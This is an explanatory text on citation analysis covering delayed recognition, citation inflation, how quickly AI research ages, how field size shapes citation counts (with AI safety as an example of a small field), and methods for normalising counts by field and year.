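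Extreme delays in recognition are much rarer. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis rose sharply in 2002. Among the thousand papers with the highest scores for delayed recognition, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. This suggests that many began to attract citations when researchers in another field found a use for them. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social group, for example, had little effect for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for their algorithms.

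Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce such a revival, because its attention curve has only one peak. The model also cannot reproduce the second rise in citations to older superconductivity papers after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s.

Less extreme delays in citation matter more in practice. In the Italian data, about 14% of publications had no citations after three years, but only 7% had none after nine. So about half of the papers that were uncited at three years had been cited at least once by year nine.

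### Citation inflation

The number of citations researchers give each year has grown for decades. In *The Memory of Science* (2016), Pan, Petersen and colleagues analysed 837 million references from 32.6 million publications between 1965 and 2012. The number of publications grew by about 4% a year and the average reference list by 1.8%, so the annual number of references doubled about every 12 years.

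Citation inflation, the growth in the total number of references, makes each citation a smaller share of that total. A paper from 1965 needed 50 citations within five years to be in the top 1% of papers published that year, while a paper from 2000 needed 100. Over the same 35 years, the total number of references increased about sevenfold, based on growth rates for the natural sciences. The threshold rose much less because the number of papers sharing those references also roughly tripled, so it rose roughly in line with the length of reference lists.

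Inflation also affects researchers' h-indexes. Ipeirotis and Tian found that the average h-index ten years into a career was 4.4 for researchers who started in 1960 and 6.2 for those who started in 2010. A fixed requirement, such as an h-index of 6 for promotion, would therefore have become easier to meet even if researchers ranked no higher among their peers.

A fixed citation window does not remove the problem, because five years of citations from the 1960s came from a smaller literature than five years from the 2000s. Petersen, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to account for citation inflation in research evaluation*, propose to treat citations like money and convert nominal values into real ones. To do this, one multiplies the citations that a paper received in each year s by a deflator:

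real citations = Σₛ c(s) × N(base year)/N(s),

where c(s) is the number of citations received in year s and N(s) measures the size of the literature in that year. The relevant year is the one in which the citation was given, since a paper from 1970 may still be collecting inflated citations in 2020.

Pan and colleagues base the deflator on the number of publications each year. With 4% annual growth, a citation from 1990 is worth about 2.2 citations from 2010. If the deflator were based on the total number of references, which doubles every 12 years, it would be worth about 3.2. Dividing by publications shows roughly what share of the literature cited a paper, while dividing by references shows the paper's share of all citations given. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone who reports deflated counts should say which they used.

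The correction for inflation is large for comparisons across generations. Petersen and his co-authors find that nominal counts often understate the impact of earlier researchers by 100% or more. The correction matters less over short periods. At the overall growth rate of 5.6% a year, three years of inflation add about 18%, whereas the paper in the worked example more than doubles its count between ages two and four. Comparing a paper with the mean of its own cohort also deals with inflation, since every paper in the cohort can be cited by the same growing literature.

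Growth in the literature raises recent citations to old papers, but it cannot by itself produce the extreme sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues effectively tested this on physics papers by shuffling citations at random while keeping the number of references in each year the same. The highest score in the shuffled data was 30, against 1,722 for one real paper.

### How fast does AI research age?

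Papers in artificial intelligence mostly cite very recent work. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, examined the references in three neighbouring areas that all deal with scoring the output of AI systems. Reward models produce scores for training a system, evaluation metrics measure how well it performs, and "LLM-as-a-judge" means asking a language model to do the grading. For papers published in 2025, he found:

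| Topic of the citing papers | Mean age of cited papers | Share less than two years old |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 3.6 years | 62.2% |
| LLM-as-a-judge | 3.8 years | 68.5% |
| Evaluation metrics | 5.0 years | 46.8% |

Gehrmann selected papers by keyword and found only 43 on LLM-as-a-judge for the latest year, which makes that row the least certain. He thinks the low ages suggest that reward model research is moving quickly and that new results soon make its benchmarks irrelevant.

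The trend extends beyond these topics. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) reports that the mean age of references in AI papers fell from 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022, while it rose on average outside computer science. According to *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), papers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, cited a growing share of older work from 1990 to 2014, but by 2021 the share had dropped to its lowest level on record. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) compares 20 fields and calls this neglect of older work "citation amnesia."

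*The Time Dimension of Science* (2017) distinguishes the age of the references in today's papers, measured back from the citing papers, from the age at which a paper receives its citations, measured forward from its own publication. In a growing field, the first is lower than the second because most of the papers available to cite are new. The low age of references in AI papers therefore does not by itself show that AI papers are soon forgotten.

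A small model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a paper's yearly citations decline exponentially and arrive, on average, T years after publication. Suppose also that the number of papers in the field grows at a continuous rate g. There are then exp(−ga) times as many papers of age a as new ones, and the mean age of references is

1/(1/T + g).

With T = 10 years and no growth, the mean reference is ten years old. The number of papers at NeurIPS grew by an average of 26% a year from 2014 to 2024, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, g is about 0.23 and the mean reference age drops to 3.0 years. Papers in this imaginary field still receive citations over as long a period as before, although its reference lists appear even more skewed toward recent work than those on reward models.

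Growth could also explain part of the contrast that Gehrmann found. In his search counts, papers mentioning reward models were multiplying while those mentioning evaluation metrics had begun to decline. The low reference ages therefore do not establish that AI papers lose their readers quickly. Showing that would require following AI papers forward from publication and adjusting for the growing number of papers that could cite them. Ipeirotis and Tian found that rankings of computer science papers from 1985 to 1995 settled no faster than those in physics or medicine, though computer science research now moves very differently.

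If more than 60% of the references in an area of AI are to papers under two years old, those papers receive most of the area's new citations. Comparisons of AI papers often involve papers this recent, and a difference of a few months in publication date has a large effect on their counts.

### Months and preprint dates

In the worked example, the paper's citation count doubles from about 4 at 12 months to about 8 at 18 months, but grows by only 4% between 8 and 8½ years.

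Grouping papers by calendar year is therefore too coarse for comparing new ones. At the end of 2025, a paper from January 2024 is nearly two years old and one from December 2024 is about one. With the example's numbers, the first has about 13 citations and the second 4, though they are equally good. If papers age faster, with a median ageing time of two years instead of four, the gap is only slightly smaller, and the older paper still has about 2.5 times as many citations.

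Very short windows also leave many papers with no citations to compare. Ma and colleagues counted citations within one year for papers at seven AI conferences. At IJCAI, a general AI conference, about 16% of papers from 2020 and nearly 50% from 2024 had none. The 2024 figure may partly reflect indexing delays, as their data end in October 2025. Without the one-year limit, an average of only 3.7% of IJCAI papers had no citations.

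A paper's age in months depends on the starting date, and an AI paper with several versions has several possible dates. Stanford HAI uses the latest one for the *AI Index*. If the paper in the example came out as a preprint in January 2022 and in a journal in January 2024, Stanford HAI would compare its 34 citations at the end of 2025 with the 13 citations of an equally good paper that first appeared in January 2024.

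A fixed window that starts at formal publication still favours papers that were already available as preprints. Suppose two papers are equally good, but one was available as a preprint for a year before formal publication. In the two years after formal publication, that paper collects about 20 citations and the other 13, even without counting citations to the preprint. This is because its window covers its second and third years of attention, while the other paper's window includes the slow first year. Starting each window when the paper first became public removes this advantage, provided the database links citations to all versions.

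Posting a paper early may increase its citations by more than the extra time alone would. In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) studied 4,392 papers from leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016, all posted at some point on the preprint server arXiv. Papers posted before acceptance received 65% more citations in the calendar year after the conference than papers posted later (95% confidence interval: 41% to 94%). The comparison adjusted for the conference, the highest h-index among the authors and the time since posting.

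The adjustment for time is the hardest part to trust. Papers posted early have also been online longer, so the two effects are difficult to separate, and Feldman and colleagues were surprised to find almost no effect of time itself. In the worked example, a paper posted six months before the start of the year would receive 26% more citations that year than one posted three months before. Some of the 65% could therefore still be due to age.

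Authors may also choose their best work to post early. In an earlier study that Feldman and colleagues cite, Henk Moed attributed the higher citation rate of physics papers on arXiv to both their quality and their earlier availability. Feldman and colleagues do not claim that posting early causes more citations. They suggest an experiment in which a conference asks its authors for volunteers and randomly chooses which of them post their drafts before the acceptance decision.

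## Do papers in larger fields get more citations?

Papers published in the same month can belong to fields of very different sizes. Luo (2025) reports in *ICLR Points* that three leading machine learning conferences published 22,851 papers between 2019 and 2023, while three leading conferences on algorithms and complexity published 2,121. Luo expects citation counts to be higher in areas that publish more, which is a common view.

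Papers in larger fields do not get more citations on average. A larger field has more authors who might cite a given paper, but it also has more papers they could cite instead, and these two effects cancel. However, the most-cited paper in a large field tends to have more citations than the most-cited paper in a small one.

### Why size cancels out of the average

Suppose that a field is closed, so its papers cite only each other, and that a database records every reference. Each paper gives r references, a share p(a) of which goes to papers of age a. The field publishes N(t) papers in year t, and this number grows at a continuous rate g, so N(t + a) = N(t)exp(ga).

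Papers from year t receive the citations of age a from papers published in year t + a. Each of those later papers gives r × p(a) references to year t, which makes r × p(a) × N(t)exp(ga) references in total. The N(t) papers from year t share them, so each gets r × p(a) × exp(ga) on average. Adding up over all ages gives

mean lifetime citations = r ∫ p(a) exp(ga) da.

The number of papers, N(t), has dropped out.

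Suppose that r is 20, g is 0.1 and every reference is to a paper exactly four years old. The mean is then 20 × exp(0.4), or about 30 citations. A field that publishes 1,000 papers this year will publish about 1,492 in four years, and those papers will contain 29,840 references, or about 30 for each of this year's papers. A field that publishes 100,000 papers this year will publish about 149,200 in four years, with nearly 3 million references, which is again about 30 for each of this year's papers. If the field does not grow, the mean is r, because each reference counts as one citation to another paper in the field.

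The argument does not require steady growth. Traag and *The Time Dimension of Science* both use a more general identity, in which the total citations to one year's papers are the sum, over all later years, of the references given in each year multiplied by the share that go to those papers. Cumulative advantage does not change the mean as long as the ages of the references stay the same, because it then affects only how citations are divided among papers of the same age.

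Field size could still raise citation counts indirectly if authors in larger fields wrote longer reference lists because they had more relevant work to cite. *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time* (Althouse, West and colleagues, 2008) reports a preliminary analysis that found no evidence of such an effect.

### What makes averages differ

According to the formula, the mean citation count is proportional to the length of reference lists, so a field whose papers list 40 references averages twice as many citations per paper as one whose papers list 20. Growth also raises the mean, because citing papers then outnumber the papers they cite.

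Growth can have a large effect on citCounts in AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, counted more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts the growth over that period at 886%, or about 58% a year. If all references in such a field went to papers two years old, the average paper would eventually receive 2.5 times as many citations as it gave references. A paper published just as the growth stopped would not have this advantage, so the growth favours those who publish early in it.

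The formula omits the other two causes, which are incomplete databases and citations between fields. A reference to a book or a working paper adds nothing to the average if the database does not include that document. A field can also gain citations when papers in other fields cite its work, or lose them when its own papers cite work elsewhere.

Althouse and colleagues measured several of these effects on the impact factors of journals. For all the journals in the database together, the average impact factor is the product of four quantities:

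average impact factor = α × c × p × v.

Here α is the number of articles published this year divided by the number from the previous two years, so it depends on growth but not on size. The average article has c references. A share p of these are to work from the previous two years, and a share v of those recent references are to journals in the database. For a single field the product is only approximate, because some citations come from other fields.

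The four quantities together explained about 86% of the variation between fields in 2004. Of the explained part, coverage by the database accounted for 50%, the length of reference lists for 27%, the share of recent references for 20% and growth for only 3%. These are some of the fields:

| Field | Journals | References per article | Share to previous two years | Share of those in the database | Average impact factor |
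|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular and cell biology | 511 | 45.8 | 20.5% | 80.3% | 4.76 |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 25 | 38.2 | 21.5% | 81.3% | 4.30 |
| Physics | 503 | 24.0 | 16.7% | 78.3% | 1.91 |
| Computer science | 124 | 17.2 | 19.3% | 26.6% | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 149 | 18.5 | 8.5% | 55.2% | 0.56 |
| History | 23 | 81.8 | 10.1% | 5.9% | 0.42 |

Among the 50 fields that Althouse and colleagues list, the ten with the most journals have a median impact factor of 1.84, compared with 1.72 for the ten with the fewest. Astronomy has a twentieth as many journals as physics, but its average impact factor is more than twice as high. History has the longest reference lists of the 50 fields but the lowest impact factor, because almost all of historians' recent references are to works outside the database.

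Some differences between fields are due mainly to factors other than coverage. The impact factor in molecular biology is 8.6 times that in mathematics. Molecular biologists give 2.5 times as many references, and the share of those references that goes to recent work is 2.4 times as large. Coverage is only 1.5 times as high, and growth is about the same in both fields.

The share of recent references matters because the impact factor counts citations only to papers from the previous two years. It need not affect how many citations a paper receives over its lifetime. In a closed field that isn't growing, the mean lifetime count is r however old the references are. In a growing field, older references raise the mean. If the references in the worked example were eight years old instead of four, the mean would be 45 instead of 30, because the citations would come later, when more papers were being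 published. Mathematicians' low two-year counts are therefore a poor guide to how often others will eventually cite their papers.

The short window also helps to explain why growth contributed so little. In 48 of the 50 fields, α implies that output grew by less than 10% a year, and even 10% growth raises a two-year impact factor by only about 15% compared with no growth. The main exception was computer science, where α implies growth of about 28% a year, close to the 26% for NeurIPS. Growth of 28% would raise an impact factor by about 43%.

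Trends over time can make size look more important than it is. Between 1994 and 2005, the number of articles in the database rose by 28% and the average impact factor by 29%, but Althouse and colleagues found that the ratio α hardly changed. Reference lists grew by about 3.6% a year, which was more than enough to account for the rise in impact factor.

Marx and Bornmann (2014), in *On the causes of subject-specific citation rates in Web of Science*, emphasize coverage even more. Papers from 1990 averaged 24.7 citations in the natural sciences and 1.7 in the humanities. Yet the total number of references per paper was similar in almost all of the seven broad areas they compared, though somewhat lower in engineering. The number of references to other documents in the database did differ. For papers from 2000, it was 16.87 in the natural sciences and 1.66 in the humanities.

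Marx and Bornmann conclude that the length of reference lists hardly affects citation rates. That is probably too strong, because their areas are so broad that differences within them average out. For example, mathematics and molecular biology are both natural sciences, but their reference lists differ in length by a factor of 2.5. The comparison of the humanities with the natural sciences is persuasive, though, and it means that a low citation average can reflect what a database leaves out rather than how much researchers use each other's work. Computer scientists, who publish much of their work at conferences, had the same problem in 2004, when only 27% of their recent references went to journals in the database.

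Even when reference lists are equally long, citation rates can depend on how many of the references are recent and covered by the database. *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) reports almost identical numbers of references per paper in biology and biomedical research, but the mean impact factor in biology is less than half that in biomedical research.

Citations from other fields affect average citation counts most in small fields. Suppose that a small field publishes 2% of the papers in a discipline and that every paper in the discipline has 20 references. For each paper in the small field, there are 49 elsewhere, with 980 references in total. If 1% of those references go to the small field, its papers gain an average of about 10 citations, on top of the 20 they would average in a closed field without growth. That gain disappears if half of the small field's own references go to papers outside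 it. Either shift changes the average in the rest of the discipline by only about 0.2 citations per paper.

### The most-cited papers in a large field

The most cited papers in a larger field do usually get more citations than those in a smaller one, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. The effect is much stronger for citations because their distribution has a long tail.

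Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives a short argument for how the largest count grows. In a field of n papers, the largest count x should be near the value that a share 1/n of papers reach. In a power-law tail with exponent α that share is proportional to 1/x^(α − 1), which gives

largest count ∝ n^(1/(α − 1)).

For α = 3 this is the square root of n, so if one field has 100 times as many papers as another, its most cited paper has about ten times as many citations as the other field's most cited paper.

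The result is sensitive to the exponent. *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields* (2010) found exponents from 2.41 to 3.13 in different sets of Slovenian publications. With exponents in that range, 100 times as many papers would make the maximum 9 to 26 times as high. If counts instead follow the lognormal distribution that fits single fields, with σ² = 1.3, going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would raise the maximum only about fourfold. The maximum grows with field size in every case, but the factor of ten is a rough guide.

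If two fields have the same citation distribution, a paper has the same probability of reaching 1,000 citations in either. But if one field has 100 times as many papers, about 100 times as many of its papers will reach that count. Any list of the most-cited papers across several fields will therefore contain mostly papers from the large ones. A subfield with 2% of AI papers and a citation distribution typical of AI would have about two papers in Stanford HAI's yearly list of the 100 most-cited AI papers.

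The h-index of a conference also grows with size. Luo notes that Google Scholar gives NeurIPS an h-index of 337 for papers from the past five years, compared with 57 for STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. He rightly says it would be unrealistic to call NeurIPS papers six times as impactful. But he attributes the gap to the number of publications, which probably explains only part of it. If citation counts follow a power law with exponent α, the h-index of n papers grows in proportion to n^(1/α), or the cube root of n when α is 3. Machine learning had about 11 times as many papers as algorithms and complexity at the leading conferences, which would raise its h-index by a factor of about 2.2. A factor of six from size alone would require more than 200 times as many papers. Most of the remaining gap must come from higher counts for typical papers or a heavier tail. Faster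 growth and citations from other fields could produce both.

### Do leading papers become entrenched?

The calculation of the maximum assumes that the distribution of citations keeps the same shape as a field grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that it becomes more unequal. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90.6 million papers in Web of Science from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects. They measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it in a given year, and counted the citations each paper received that year from new papers in the same subject.

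In electrical and electronic engineering, citations were shared out as follows:

| Papers published per year | Share to top 0.1% | Share to top 1% | Share to bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

In a pure power law with an exponent of 3, the top 1% of papers would get about 10% of citations in any large field, so having more papers would not by itself make citations more concentrated. This concentration also affects ordinary papers. If the average stays the same, papers in the bottom half go from 87% of the average to about 40%. A typical paper may therefore get fewer citations in a larger field, contrary to the common view.

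The most-cited papers also kept their places for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking in the next. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the number of citations the most-cited papers received each year did not fall, while it fell by about 17% a year for papers just outside the top 1% and by about a quarter for those from the fifth percentile down.

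New papers in large subjects were less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%, and those that did got there quickly. Based on papers from 1980, the median time to reach it was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a subject with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many new papers turn to well-known ones instead. They also think that when many new ideas arrive at once, they prevent one another from spreading gradually through the field.

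Older fields tend to be larger, so age could explain the association with size. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself at different sizes and adjusted for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in size was then associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation between successive rankings, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so more than half of that association seems to come from time or from lasting differences between subjects. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. For instance, a field might grow because it has a few very productive papers to build on.

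Chance may also explain some of the stability of rankings in large fields. The leading papers in a small field might get 20 citations in a year and those in a large field 200. Random variation is larger relative to small counts, so rankings in the small field would change more even if researchers in both fields were equally likely to keep citing the classics. High counts in a small field are also more likely to fall back the following year for the same reason.

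The evidence on individual authors is harder to explain by the field's age or a change of generation. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to give a citation to a paper in the top 1% when the field was ten times as large, after adjusting for the year. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when authors published their first paper.

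A field can still make progress when its most-cited papers are entrenched. Chu and Evans mention that a 1976 paper on measuring quantities of protein has been the most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982, but they say it would be hard to call that field stagnant. Biologists can keep citing the same laboratory method while their ideas about biology change completely.

### AI safety as a small field with open borders

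AI safety research tries to identify, prevent and reduce unintended behaviour in AI systems. It makes up only about 2% of AI research, so its citation counts depend heavily on researchers outside the field. They also depend heavily on which papers one includes, because researchers don't agree on exactly where the field ends.

A 2020 bibliographic database covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its compilers listed the most-cited papers for each year since 2016. They tried to include only work motivated by concern about the safety of such AI, but warned that borderline papers, such as those related to driverless cars or to interpreting neural networks, had wider audiences and could dominate the rankings.

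One reader noticed that the database included a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust but left out another from that year by the same first author. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The compilers added it for the time being, but they thought researchers would have written it even without any concern about transformative AI. They therefore expected to remove it at the next review, which would put a different paper at the top of the list.

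Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, instead used a map that groups papers by their citation links. They picked out eight groups with a large share of safety research, containing 15,197 papers in total. Three of these groups, with 6,154 papers between them, dealt with robustness, mainly with "adversarial examples", which are inputs altered to make a model fail. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", one of the papers that introduced the idea, had more than 6,000 citations. Unless nearly every paper in the three robustness groups cited it, many of its citations must have come from elsewhere in machine learning.

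Averages for AI safety also show the effect of citations from outside the field. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, covered about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, which averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and the averages were 28 and 16. The gap may have narrowed because an especially large number of safety papers came out in 2023 and had had little time to collect citations. ETO's current data, for 2019 to 2024, don't include a new average for the whole field, but they do give averages by country, including 13 citations for articles with Indian authors, 48.1 for those with American authors and 50.9 for those with Australian authors.

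So a small field can average many more citations per article than the larger field around it, even with modest outside interest. At 2% of AI research, safety would gain about 16 citations per article if one in three other AI articles cited one more safety paper than it otherwise would, provided that safety authors did not direct more of their own references outside the field.

ETO's averages do not show that outside interest is the cause, or that work on safety attracts more citations than other AI research of the same kind. No accepted definition of AI safety exists, so ETO wrote its own, which is very broad. It applies this definition to millions of articles using a machine learning model, which sometimes includes papers that do not belong. Prominent topics in the 2024 data included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, all of which have many readers who are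 not worried about transformative AI. The average may be quite different for the narrower field that the 2020 database was meant to cover.

Safety papers are also more likely to have American authors, who contributed to 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the American share at 18% for AI as a whole and at 36% for the most-cited tenth of articles in each year. American papers are therefore over-represented among highly cited AI research, which could explain part of safety papers' citation lead. Comparing safety papers with other AI papers from the same institutions and years would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the authors' country.

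A few papers also account for much of the average. In the current data, about 14% of American safety articles are in the most-cited tenth for their year, and these received 68% of the group's citations. The other 86% average about 18 citations each, compared with 48 for all American safety articles.

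## How are counts adjusted for field and year, and how well does it work?

The average of 48 citations for American safety articles is hard to interpret without knowing how many citations similar papers have. Analysts therefore compare a paper's citation count with the counts in its reference set, usually all papers from the same field and year. Methods differ in how they summarise those counts, and some newer ones define a separate field around each paper instead of using fixed fields.

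### Scores for a set of ten papers

The most common adjustment is the normalised citation score:

normalised citation score = c / m,

where c is the paper's citation count and m is the mean count in its reference set. The average score is then 1 in every field and year. A paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 20 gets the same score, 1.5, as a paper with 3 citations in a field that averages 2.

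Field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) also takes account of document type, so that reviews compete only with reviews. Kanellos, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *BIP! Ranker*, define it as

FWCI = c / E[c | d, y, f],

where the denominator is the expected count for papers of the same document type d, year y and field f. Their software also offers a version that applies the same citation window to the paper and its reference set. Neither version adjusts for whether a paper offers a benchmark or a model, because databases have no such categories.

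Citation counts are so skewed that a single paper can dominate the mean. Suppose a reference set has ten papers with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 13 and 170 citations. The mean is 20, so the paper with 13 citations scores 0.65, although it ranks second. Without the top paper, the mean would be 3.3 and the same paper would score 3.9.

One remedy is to take logarithms before dividing:

log-transformed score = ln(1 + c) / mean of ln(1 + c).

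The 1 is added because zero has no logarithm. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (Nunkoo and Thelwall, 2025) used this score for articles by authors in Mauritius, to stop a few highly cited articles from strongly influencing the results for the others. In the example, the paper with 13 citations scores about 1.7, and removing the top paper would raise this only to 2.4.

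A citation percentile uses only the order of the papers. The paper with 13 citations has more than eight of the other nine, which puts it at 89%. The methods compare as follows:

| Paper | Mean-based score | Log-transformed score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 citations | 0.30 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 13 citations | 0.65 | 1.7 | 89% |
| 170 citations | 8.5 | 3.4 | 100% |
| 13 citations, without the top paper | 3.9 | 2.4 | 100% |

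Logarithms and percentiles both shrink the top paper's lead. It has 13 times as many citations as the second paper, but only about twice the log-transformed score. The log-transformed score also adjusts less fully for field. If every count in the set were ten times as high, the mean-based scores and percentiles would stay the same, but the top paper's log-transformed score would fall from 3.4 to 2.4. This gives leading papers in fields with few citations a small advantage.

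Most real reference sets have far more than ten papers, but some have fewer. Nunkoo and Thelwall compared the Mauritian articles only with one another, within four broad areas and seven publication years. They had 21 articles in the arts and humanities, an average of three per reference set. A score of 1 in their data also means the average for Mauritius, which may differ from the world average.

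### Averaging the scores

The choice of score matters even more for groups of papers. Suppose one group published the papers with 170 and 0 citations and another published those with 13 and 6. The first group's average is far higher on the mean-based score (4.3 against 0.5), slightly higher on the log-transformed score (1.7 against 1.5), but much lower on percentiles (50% against 83%).

Tang (2025), in *How large is the error effect*, argues that nobody should average percentiles or log-transformed scores, because equal steps on these scales do not correspond to equal numbers of citations. Tang tested how much this matters using 2014 articles from a thousand universities in each of four fields. Universities' average percentiles correlated with their average raw counts at 0.91 in physics, but only 0.77 in chemistry. Lomonosov Moscow State University moved 159 places in the physics ranking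 when percentiles replaced raw counts. Mean-based scores agreed perfectly with raw counts because, within a single field and year, they divide every count by the same number.

Tang calls the disagreement an error, though a relatively small one overall. That judgment assumes that every citation should count equally, whichever paper receives it. In the example, one group produced one very influential paper and the other produced two fairly influential ones, and arithmetic is not enough to decide which is worth more. Haunschild and Bornmann, whom Tang cites, objected to an earlier version of the argument because it made no comparison with an outside standard such as peer review.

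Tang also found that the size of the disagreement depends significantly on whether the publications are homogeneous. The single-field test used only articles from a single year, so its sample was homogeneous in both document type and year. The ten-paper example shows why filtering by document type can matter. If the paper with 170 citations is a review, removing it moves the paper with 13 citations from below average to above average on the mean-based score. On the log-transformed score, that paper is above average with or without the review.

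### Does a score of 3 mean the same in every field?

Dividing by the mean makes the average score the same in every field, but it doesn't guarantee that high scores are equally common in every field. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, claimed that they are. In their data on papers from 1999, papers with 100 citations were about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. After they divided by field averages, the distributions for all the fields they studied nearly coincided.

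They also ranked papers from all these fields together and measured what share of each field's papers reached the top 20%. The standard deviation of these shares was 12.4 percentage points with raw counts and 1.15 with normalised scores, close to the 1.09 expected from chance alone.

By this measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations scores higher than a developmental biology paper with 100 (3.5 versus 2.6). Radicchi and colleagues add that the aerospace paper is not necessarily more important, because a leading paper in a very narrow speciality may matter less to science as a whole.

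*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the analysis with 184 fields instead of 14. Across all fields, 10% of articles had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If the distributions were the same, the share in each field would be close to 10%. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. The fields' shares in 1994 and 1999 had a correlation of 0.69, so the differences were mostly not random.

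Uncited papers explain much of the disagreement. Radicchi and colleagues left them out and reported that including them made no difference to the results. When Waltman and colleagues also left them out, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the 9% to 11% range, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

Leaving uncited papers out of a field's average raises it. About two thirds of aerospace articles had no citations, and the field's average was 5.65 in the first study, which included only cited papers, but 1.99 in the second, which also included uncited ones. With the lower average, the paper with 20 citations would score 10 instead of 3.5. The two data sets also differed in other ways, so uncited papers may not account for the whole gap.

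An uncited paper's percentile depends heavily on how ties are treated. Tang's formula gives each paper the percentage of papers with the same number of citations or fewer, which would put an uncited aerospace paper at about 67%. Counting only papers with fewer citations would put it at 0%. Anyone who averages percentiles across fields therefore needs to say how they treat ties.

The distributions also differed much more when Waltman and colleagues counted citations over three years instead of ten. This is a problem for comparing recent papers, which have not been out long enough for a longer count.

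Waltman and colleagues think it is right to divide a paper's citations by the mean for its field and year. A field with many very high scores may have a few highly influential papers and many unimportant ones, and forcing its distribution to match those of other fields would give the influential papers too little credit. This is possible, but citation counts alone cannot confirm it. Percentiles instead allow every field the same share of top papers. Even the mean-based score assumes that the average paper has equal impact in every field.

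### How much of the inequality comes from fields?

In *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo (2013) estimated how much of the inequality in citation counts comes from differences between fields. They used 4.4 million articles from 1998 to 2003 in 22 broad fields, with a five-year citation window. They assumed that papers at the same percentile of their fields have the same influence. So if papers at the 80th percentile have twice as many citations in one field as in another, the whole difference counts as a difference in citation practices.

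Crespo and colleagues found that differences between fields accounted for about 14% of overall inequality in citation counts. Dividing each count by its field's mean reduced this to about 2%. They also calculated "exchange rates" from the middle of the distributions. At these rates, 10 citations in science as a whole are equivalent to 12.1 in clinical medicine and 4.4 in engineering. Adjusting counts with these rates worked about as well as dividing by the mean.

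The 14% matters because it is a share of an enormous inequality, most of which lies between highly and rarely cited papers in the same field. The average paper had 20.4 citations in molecular biology and genetics and 2.4 in mathematics, so ignoring the field would badly distort a comparison between them. The drop to 2% is good evidence that dividing by means removes most of the differences between these 22 fields. It does not show that the fields have equal influence, because Crespo and colleagues assumed this from the start, and it does not measure differences within each field.

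### Clinical and basic research

A paper's score can change greatly with the field an analyst assigns it to. With the averages from Crespo and colleagues, a paper with 10 citations on the border between mathematics and molecular biology scores 4.2 as mathematics and 0.5 as molecular biology. Ke, Gates and Barabási (2023), in *A network-based normalized impact measure reveals successful periods of scientific discovery*, found that 36% of 26.8 million papers in Web of Science had more than one field label. When they calculated conventional scores, they gave each of these papers the highest score from any of its labels.

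Citation rates can also differ widely within a field. In business and management research, papers on management and strategy averaged nearly four times as many citations as papers on public administration, according to *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015).

van Eck, Waltman and colleagues (2013), in *Citation Analysis May Severely Underestimate the Impact of Clinical Research*, mapped such differences in 32 medical fields. For each field they selected 2,000 characteristic terms from the titles and abstracts of papers from 2006 to 2010. They placed terms that often occurred together close to each other on a map, and coloured each term by the average normalised score of the papers that used it.

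The maps showed that papers in some areas had two or even three times as many citations as papers in other areas of the same field. Work on clinical interventions, especially surgery, tended to be cited less than the field average, while basic and diagnostic research tended to be cited more. The contrast was clearest in clinical neurology, where neurosurgery was cited less than average.

If a field averages 10 citations per paper and its surgical area averages 5, a surgical paper with 8 citations scores 0.8 relative to the whole field but 1.6 relative to surgical papers. A hospital department that mainly studies operations could look weak on the first score and strong on the second.

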